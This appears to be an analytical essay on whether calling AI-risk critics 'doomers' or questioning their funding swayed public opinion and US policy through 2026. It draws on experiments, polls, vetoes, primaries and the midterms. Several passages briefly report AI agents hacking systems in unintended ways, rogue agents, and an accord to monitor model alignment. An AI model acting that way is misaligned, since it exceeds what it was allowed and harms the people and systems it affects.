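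Counting how often people use a word doesn't show whether it persuades anyone either. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, along with interviews with 57 people who work in the field. It identifies whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates, and notes that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on familiar ways of framing the issue. That fits the way "doomer" lumps several opinions together, but the study doesn't measure whether a particular word changes anyone's mind.

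### Experiments on attacking the speaker

Psychologists have run experiments on accusations against scientists that resemble the ones against AI's critics. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American students a list of scientific claims. Six of the claims being tested stood alone, and six others came with one extra sentence attacking the research or the researcher. One claim, attributed to a Dr. Martinez, was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants also read that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years, and others that his degree came from a university with very low standards.

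Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the researchers compared these ratings with the average rating for the same claim on its own. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. The table gives each effect's size in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Effect among students | Effect among adults |
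|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The researcher had faked data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The researcher had faked data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The researcher had a degree from a poor university | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues thought the researcher was sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

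The last two effects are too small to distinguish from chance, but a conflict of interest reduced acceptance of a claim about as much as a real flaw in the study did. If half of an audience accepts a claim and opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.41 would reduce acceptance to about 34%, and an effect of 0.58 to about 28%.

If this carries over to AI, asking who pays Encode should harm critics more than calling them "doomers", at least when listeners take that word to mean someone who reasons badly. "Cult" is harder to classify because it suggests both gullible followers and dishonest leaders. The result also applies to Huang's reassurances.

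There is some evidence that participants disregarded the compromised researcher but didn't conclude that he was wrong. The paper reports that one claim, rated on its own, averaged 3.03, which is slightly favourable on a scale where 3.5 is neutral and lower ratings are more favourable. Adding 0.59, the average shift for a conflict of interest among students, would bring that claim to 3.62, close to neutral. A sensible listener would respond in the same way to a warning from somebody who would have given it whether or not it was true, but one claim out of twelve is weak evidence.

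The experiment's effects are probably larger than a podcast remark would have. Its claims were invented or unfamiliar, so participants had no opinions to defend, whereas most adults have at least seen a film about machines turning on people. The questionnaire stated the conflict of interest as fact, while Sacks's listeners heard an insinuation from an investor, and the people he named could reply. Dr. Martinez's funder would sell more powder if people believed him, but explaining how Tallinn would profit from Encode's warnings takes several more steps. Barnes and colleagues also asked for opinions a moment after the accusation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

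### Experiments on labels

Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, tested the label "conspiracy theory", which sounds at least as damaging as "doomer". He asked 150 Americans how likely various claims were, such as that the government carries out terrorist acts on its own soil. He called the claims "conspiracy theories" for 67 participants and "ideas" for the other 83. The average rating was 2.46 out of 5 in both groups.

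One experiment tested whether people are less likely to believe accusations when they are called conspiracy theories. It showed 802 people a news story, invented so that they wouldn't already have an opinion about it, in which Canada's ruling party denied misusing public money to win an election. Half saw the headline "Conspiracy Theories Emerge" and half saw "Corruption Allegations Emerge". On a 7-point scale, average endorsement of the accusations was 4.81 with the "conspiracy" headline and 4.89 with the "corruption" headline. The difference, 0.07 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. BPS's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* describes a later study in which the label also didn't change how seriously people took a statement or how believable they found it.

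Wood had expected the label "conspiracy theory" to make people more skeptical of a claim. He suggests that it didn't because films and television have made conspiracy theories seem glamorous, or because the term has weakened now that people use it for ordinary suspicion about politicians. "Doomer" may have weakened in the same way, since people now apply it both to Yudkowsky and to those who worry about chatbots spreading misinformation.

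These experiments can't rule out a small effect. With about 400 people in each group, Wood could expect to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more, but he would have needed about 3,200 in each to reliably detect 0.07. An effect of 0.07 would move an evenly divided audience by about three percentage points, and politicians spend a lot of money to move opinion that much.

Neither study looked at repetition. Wood's participants saw one headline, while someone who follows technology news may have heard AI's critics called doomers hundreds of times, often by people they admire. Because "doomer" describes a person rather than a claim, it is more like the remark about the sloppy researcher than the label "conspiracy theory", but that remark did no measurable harm either.

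A label might make people reluctant to speak without changing what they believe. Earlier research that Wood cites found that online commenters mostly used "conspiracy theory" for other people's beliefs, very rarely for their own, and argued hard when somebody else applied it to theirs. Similarly, few people who worry about AI call themselves doomers. If the word has this effect on them, an anonymous questionnaire will miss it. The Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement partly to overcome this kind of reluctance to speak.

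### How well the extinction warning works on its own

If the public is not alarmed about AI, the reason may be that the warning itself is not very alarming, rather than that the accusations worked. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published an experiment with 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

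The experiment included no accusers, so participants had not seen anyone mock the extinction warning before they read it. Of the emotions measured, only anger predicted action. People were also more willing to act against harms that were already happening and harms to others they felt responsible for. Extinction a few years from now does not fit these conditions well.

But being willing to act is different from being worried. Someone can think that AI may well kill everyone and still see no point in signing a petition, or can care more about a nearby data centre because a petition might stop it. Britain may also differ from the United States, where Social Change Lab had also proposed to run the experiment. According to its proposal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, the group wanted the results to help campaigners. That aim doesn't obviously favour a low score for extinction,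 since the campaigners it names include people in AI safety.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, suggests psychological reasons for the weakness. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and see no role for themselves in a story in which everybody dies. Some of its authors are advocates who want the movement to talk about jobs and children instead. Their argument doesn't depend on Huang or Andreessen having influenced anybody. The size of PauseAI's largest protest, which drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, can also be explained without their influence. At about the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead.

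In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe. It did not reduce their concern about AI's immediate harms, though critics like Gebru might have feared it would.

The best evidence that concern has declined comes from a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. It reported that 36% were concerned about losing control of AI, down from 67% two years before. A successful campaign against the doomers might have caused this drop, but so might people's growing familiarity with chatbots, as they used them every day and nothing terrible happened. The drop is also steep enough to raise doubts about whether the two surveys asked the same question of similar groups of people. And it would be surprising if remarks aimed mostly at Americans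 had worked so well in five countries.

### Opinion from 2023 to the summer of 2026

The public has been wary of AI since the campaign against doomers began. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in another YouGov poll for the institute that September, 63% of 1,118 people said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

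The institute that paid for both polls favours caution and has taken money from Tallinn's fund, so the wording deserves some suspicion. But pollsters without that interest have found similar attitudes. The Pew Research Center found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Gallup found in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In a 2026 NBC News poll, 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative.

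Pew found that experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public. This makes it harder to argue either that a few alarmed experts have frightened everybody else or that the public has simply listened to the experts.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. It was published around the time Huang was dismissing such predictions. One in five people expected AI to cause civil unrest.

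The balance of opinion seems to have changed little between the first and last of these polls. In 2023, 72% wanted a slower pace and 8% a faster one. In October 2026, 64% thought the pace too fast and 8% too slow. The questions differ, and the second poll let people say that the pace was "about right", which 27% did, so the apparent fall from 72% to 64% may not be real. Still, Americans favoured caution by a wide margin at both ends of a campaign that lasted more than three years. This series has no comparable poll from before Andreessen's essay, so it can't show whether the essay had an immediate effect.

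### September and October 2026

The main change in September was that people cared more about AI. David Shor of Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, said that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz quotes Shor's figures, in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses in the next five to ten years. AI still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues on Shor's list, roughly level with crime. The posts that Mowshowitz reproduces don't include a sample size or exact dates.

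The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on how the pollster asks. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, days after Coxon's resignation. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of that and 26% a moderate one. The total, 63%, is close to Shor's figure. When Ipsos asked in October how high the risk was, only 33% said there was a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is close to the 37% who gave the top two answers in the Politico poll. About a third of Americans seem to be very worried about extinction, and nearly another third somewhat worried.

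When Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% didn't want one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most people worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but very few want to stop AI completely. They would rather slow it down than stop it, partly because they want the United States to stay ahead of China. So the public is closer to reform advocates such as Encode than to PauseAI, and some of the 48% probably chose a pause because the question didn't mention anything milder.

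### Whether only Republicans moved

Sacks, Krishnan and Trump all spoke for a Republican administration, and by October Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". If their remarks persuaded anyone, it was probably Republicans. The table compares the parties on several questions. Politico's pollster grouped people by their 2024 vote, while the other two pollsters grouped them by the party they favour now.

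| Poll | Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, mid-September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Politico, mid-September | At least a significant risk of that | 37% | 43% | 34% |
| Politico, mid-September | AI development should pause | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |
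| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |

The gap between the parties on extinction was 9 points in September and 16 in October, and Republicans account for nearly all the difference between those figures. We would expect this pattern if a partisan campaign had succeeded. CBS also found in mid-September that opinions on AI didn't closely follow party, while the AP-NORC poll a few weeks later found a party gap of around 25 points.

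I wouldn't lean on this much, though, for reasons anybody who compares polls will recognise.

The pollsters asked different questions, sorted people into parties differently, and had smaller samples for each party than for the whole country, so the measured gap between parties could widen by a few points without any real change in opinion. There is also little earlier polling to compare. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 72% of the sample wanted to slow AI down, and 42% supported Trump. Even if everyone else wanted to slow AI down, at least a third of Trump's supporters must have wanted to as well. The true share was probably much higher, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

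Answers to other questions in the October poll suggest that the gap on extinction is an ordinary partisan difference. The parties are furthest apart on whether AI is highly likely to increase economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans believe. That 30-point gap is almost twice the gap on extinction, and people who worry about inequality aren't called doomers. Republicans are also more inclined to trust Trump on most subjects, so their doubts about extinction may reflect loyalty to him rather than the influence of Sacks's remarks about donors.

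Many Republicans were still worried about AI. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 55% told Ipsos there was a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Few Americans in either party thought one party handled AI better than the other.

### Jobs and data centres

Much of the hostility to AI has nothing to do with extinction. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and for him, as for many people, practical worries and the fear of extinction probably mix.

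Public opinion turned against data centres before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all date the change to February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity bills, and at least 71% in other polls opposed having a data centre near them, making data centres less popular than nuclear plants. In October, about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the country.

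Calling people doomers does not address complaints about electricity bills, so the accusers would have faced this opposition even if they had convinced the public that AI's critics were hysterical. The opposition also makes September harder to interpret, because people who already disliked the industry had a reason to believe a warning about it that they might have ignored in 2023.

The industry's more positive message has had slightly more success. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, though only 42% say it is good for society. Lehane may therefore be right that companies should explain the benefits better, but many people who already benefit think AI is bad for everyone else.

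### Whether the attacks slowed the rise

National polls can't show whether the attacks reduced public worry about AI, because they don't measure how opinion would have changed without the attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that worry rose from 40% to 60% of the public but would otherwise have reached 70%. Pollsters would see a 20-point rise and might well conclude that the attacks had failed, even though they had held worry down by 10 points.

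If researchers had asked the same people the same questions for several years, they could compare those people's views before and after they started following Sacks or Andreessen. That would be better evidence of persuasion than comparing followers with non-followers, because people tend to follow those they already agree with.

A large majority of the public favoured caution despite the attacks, so the attacks can't have had a very large effect unless support for caution would otherwise have been almost unanimous. The experiments suggest that hearing the word "doomer" once has little effect. A funding accusation could have a much larger effect, but only on people who hear it, believe it and don't already know the speaker's own interests. In 2023, 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, which puts the industry in a poor position to question other people's motives.

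The attacks may have affected how much attention AI received more than which side people took. If AI ranks 22nd among voters' concerns, a candidate can ignore it even though most voters want it to slow down. Mockery might have helped keep it there by making the subject embarrassing to raise. But AI might also have ranked low because voters worried more about food prices, and because most people had never encountered an AI system that frightened them.

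An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. One group would read a warning from a named researcher, another would read the same warning after a remark calling him a doomer, a third would learn who funds him, and a fourth would read a counterargument. With about 400 people in each group, researchers could detect effects as large as those Barnes and colleagues found for conflicts of interest, and probably some half as large. Social Change Lab's proposal budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its message tests, less than marketing agencies working on the industry's behalf offered influencers for three TikTok videos.

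## Whether policymakers were persuaded

Mockery that doesn't persuade most voters could still affect policy if it persuaded a few hundred policymakers. A governor can veto a state bill, and a few senators can block a federal one. Politicians are also easier to study than voters because they publish veto messages and cast recorded votes, though their stated reasons aren't always their real ones.

### What would count as persuasion

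An official who calls AI's critics doomers was not necessarily persuaded by company leaders. He may have held that opinion for years, or he may be pleasing an audience. It is stronger evidence if he cites the critics' alleged fanaticism or funding as his reason for a decision, but politicians tend to give whichever reason sounds best. Company leaders changed policy only if he would have decided differently without their accusations.

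We can't directly test whether accusations against AI companies' critics persuaded policymakers, but we can ask whether policymakers' stated reasons match the accusers' arguments, whether they changed their positions after hearing those arguments, and whether they would have made the same decision for other reasons. Usually they would have. A senator who raises money from technology investors, worries about China and belongs to a party whose leader opposes regulation has enough reasons to vote against a safety bill without hearing that a Skype co-founder funds its supporters.

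### The veto of SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the attorney general sue violators. Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety were among the sponsors. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024.

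Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and some opponents also criticized the people behind it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, and critics said he stood to profit from the audits the bill would require. He gave up his stake that summer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The table sets his veto message beside the opponents' main arguments.

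| What opponents argued | What Newsom wrote |
|---|---|
| The fears behind the bill are science fiction | He disagreed with people who see no problem to solve, and said California couldn't wait for a catastrophe |
| Only Washington should regulate frontier models | A California-only approach may well be justified if Congress doesn't act |
| The bill would hold back innovation | He partly agreed, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California |
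| It would burden start-ups and open-source developers | He didn't make this argument, and objected that the bill covered only the largest models |
| Its sponsors are cultists or stand to profit | Nothing |

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is almost the reverse of the regulatory capture argument, which faults safety laws for burdening small developers. At a conference twelve days before the veto, though, he raised one of the industry's worries, a "chilling effect" on open-source AI.

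Newsom accepted part of the industry's argument about innovation but, at least in writing, none of its argument about the critics. He also faced many other pressures. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected present harms such as discrimination, which is closer to Timnit Gebru's objection than to Andreessen's. The companies that lobbied against the bill also pay a good deal of tax in California.

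The industry's opposition as a whole probably contributed to the veto, but there is no sign that the personal accusations added anything to it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator about the same kinds of catastrophe. If he had come to believe that a sect had invented the danger, he would probably have vetoed that bill too.

### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Few people had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the package, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted no. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

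The opposition Woolf describes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* had little to do with extinction. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, and 16 other governors objected to losing the power to protect their citizens. Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who championed the ban, offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that would have shortened it to five years. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to Blackburn's office.

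The ban had more support than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it once it was clear that the ban would fail. The 47 Democrats and their allies needed four Republicans to win the vote, and Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels besides Blackburn.

The vote is strong evidence that the industry could lose in a Republican Senate, but it provides little evidence about whether the accusations against AI's critics persuade policymakers. Sanders or Bannon would have been hard to portray as doomers paid by effective altruists, and a senator could vote to let Texas protect its children without having any opinion on superintelligence.

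In December 2025 Trump tried another route, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. One of its stated reasons was that fifty different sets of rules are hard on start-ups, an argument David Sacks had made in October when he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. This is the closest match in any of these cases between an accuser's argument and an official act. But Sacks, who needed no persuading, was already the president's adviser on AI, and the order gave him a part in drafting a federal law to override the states. Trump also told the drafters to leave child-safety laws alone, which suggests that the governors' and parents' arguments had some influence.

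### Alex Bores's primary

Bores, a New York state assemblyman, was the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, an AI transparency law that the governor signed in December 2025. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, the super PAC network Leading the Future set out to defeat him. On 10 December, Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements, including one in his district, and called for leaders who don't "play ideological games" with the economy and national security.

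In that advertisement, the group claimed to voters that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this inaccurate. People associated with effective altruism had donated to Bores, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest. The insinuation depends on treating a whole movement as one donor.

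Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him. But according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, over $13 million of it from a group that Anthropic funds indirectly. The retiring congressman and the governor endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, backed him with at least $10 million.

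Betting odds suggest that the attack may even have helped Bores. When Leading the Future entered the race, the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance and Lasher 61%. On the eve of the vote, it gave Bores 31% and Lasher 68%. Both gained as other candidates faded, but Bores went from about a sixth of Lasher's chances to nearly half. The attack brought him national press coverage and, according to Transformer, helped to bring in the money that safety groups spent on him. Bettors were reacting to that money as well as to the attack, so the odds can't isolate the attack's effect. Polls in May put the two men within four points of each other, with Bores ahead in some and Lasher in others. In a race that close, Leading the Future's advertisements, Bloomberg's money or the endorsements could have decided the outcome, and the result can't separate their effects.

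The winner, Lasher, doesn't oppose regulation. He supports a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that had taken an interest in the race that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

Leading the Future also wanted to frighten other candidates. It was following the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost in 2024. The spending on Bores would have been worth the money, whatever the result in Manhattan, if other politicians had then stayed quiet about AI. But by the autumn many were speaking out about it. Brown won back a Senate seat in November after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

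### Trump and Vance in September 2026

After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, the president and vice president both repeated versions of the accusations within two days.

| Speaker and occasion | About the people giving warnings | Said on the same occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, to reporters in Ireland, 13 September | "Negative forces" are raising things that "won't happen" | |
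| Trump, on Truth Social, 14 September | Fear of AI taking over the world is a "HOAX", and there is a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres | Only China is happy about it |
| Trump, by phone to the All-In Summit, 14 September | "The whole thing is a hoax" | "We have to be a little bit careful" |
| Vance, to reporters, reported on 14 September | The companies' appeals for regulation feel like a "Trojan horse" | AI has obvious risks, and Congress and the White House should agree on rules |

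The Irish remark comes from Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* (2026), the posts from ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and the phone call from CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*.

Jensen Huang took the president's call during a live on-stage interview at a conference run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and put him on speakerphone. The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Sacks had been talking of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and interprets Trump's posts as attaching his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. This interpretation is plausible and fits the timing.

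But "hoax" is Trump's own word, which he has used for climate change, the Russia investigation and the affordability crisis. Basu also points out that Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start, and that the industry offers him a race with China, a booming stock market and a lot of construction. So the accusers may have given him a reason to dismiss the warnings, but his opinion almost certainly didn't come from them.

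Trump and Vance also disagree about the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would bankrupt the labs, the labs can't be asking for them to lock in their dominance. Vance's "Trojan horse" remark is closer to the capture theory, but IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* notes that he named no company and didn't explain what he thought the firms hoped to gain. The Dossier, a newsletter that writes of a "doomer" campaign, presents the remark as a warning about rules that protect incumbents. It also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had taken up the attack on effective altruism.

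When asked about a pause, Vance said the government was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. This suggests he had adopted the accusers' suspicion of their critics but not their conclusion about regulation.

### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Altman.

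The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it independently, and a board committee would receive reports from all of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Nothing in the accord is legally binding, but Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

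If Trump had literally believed that the danger was a hoax, he would have had no reason to want boards to supervise the alignment of AI models. Huang, who had called the end of humanity "complete nonsense", signed as well. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a variant of the word Yudkowsky and Soares use for what they say nobody should build.

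The Hugging Face attack probably did more to bring about the accord than anything the critics or their accusers had said. The promise about unintended hacking describes what OpenAI's agents had done in July, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Americans were worried about AI. Altman and Amodei had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so accepting the auditor was a small concession. A company that feared a binding law, or a president who opposed one, might also have welcomed a voluntary agreement to point to.

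Trump's position on binding rules hadn't changed. The accusers got the outcome they wanted from him, since no company acquired a new legal duty, but he had wanted the same outcome before September. The signatories did leave open the possibility of binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

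### Halt advocates and witnesses in Congress

Members of Congress were inviting in people the White House was dismissing. Nate Soares, who wants superintelligence development stopped, told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Mowshowitz quotes his account of a meeting in Washington that he had planned with one representative. About six members came through, asking "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" Their questions suggest they took him seriously, but the story is Soares's own, and it doesn't show that they would vote for a halt.

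The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seems to have persuaded Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Mowshowitz, Casar took the danger from AI seriously after reading the book, which prepared him to react to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the three people Sacks had accused of spreading Coxon's thread for a common funder, and Chris Painter, the president of METR. Jaan Tallinn has funded both organisations. If the senators had believed Sacks's accusation, they would probably have avoided these witnesses, or at least questioned them about the money. An X user who watched the whole two-and-a-half-hour hearing reported that most senators understood the technical terms, that all of them wanted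 stricter liability for developers, and that one asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. He was delighted by the hearing, and a subcommittee that chooses to hold one on this subject isn't a fair sample of the Senate.

Cruz's change in behavior is more telling, because a year earlier he had fought to stop states from regulating AI. By 10 September he was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. Coxon had resigned only two days before, so the summer's cyberattacks probably did more to prompt the talks, with the resignation adding urgency. Cruz may also still prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, in which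 case he has changed his method more than his aim.

None of this produced a law that month. On 15 September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed. The accusers hadn't made AI safety unmentionable in Congress, as they might have hoped to, and September's events had made it much easier to raise. It is impossible to know whether members would have gone further if nobody had been calling the warnings a hoax, though loyalty to Trump would have held some Republicans back either way.

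### The midterms

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future won most of the races it entered on 3 November 2026, while its opponent Public First entered fewer races and won a smaller share of them. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled at the time of the article.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
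| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Best-known defeat | Darline Graham, Senate, South Carolina | Bores, House primary, New York |

The 85% win rate is weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and a group that backs only certain winners will have a perfect record without changing a vote. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED's finding that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, after the network and a closely linked super PAC had put more than $4 million into the race.

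Both networks had pulled back by then. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future had also lost donors besides Brockman, who withdrew after OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

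Some of the winning candidates the group backed also disagreed with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. Public First backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a seat in the House.

The election result cannot be put down to AI alone, because the president's party usually loses seats at midterms and Trump's approval had been low for a year. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people are more likely to say that about an issue when a pollster mentions it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned more against data centres and billionaires than on the risk of extinction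 from AI. It also quotes a Republican lobbyist, Greta Joynes, who said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Competition with China seems to matter more to officials than to voters.

The warnings did get into the campaign, but as a criticism of the people who gave them. Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator, said in his victory speech that tech titans build bunkers while warning that their own creation risks human extinction. His targets presumably included Amodei and Altman.

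### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their proposals go well beyond transparency. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democrats have asked five frontier labs to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The industry most wanted Congress to override state laws, which is now far less likely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that at least one incoming member, William Lawrence of Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development.

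Democrats disagree about how to regulate AI and who should be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction, a dispute that also has nothing to do with doomers.

Le Pogam's worry about Amodei's proposals, that officials could abuse a power to block models, is the part of the accusers' case most likely to survive. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* calls for narrow thresholds and a judge's approval before officials can shut a model down. A legislator can accept that argument without believing anyone is lying about the danger.

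Huang's standing in Congress has fallen for an unrelated reason. In November he admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and he appeared before senators in early December. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that his conduct showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" when he says that the government shouldn't regulate his business. His conduct may be a good reason to check chip exports more closely, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. Warren judged Huang's argument by his character, as Huang had done when he accused chief executives who warned about AI of having a "God complex".

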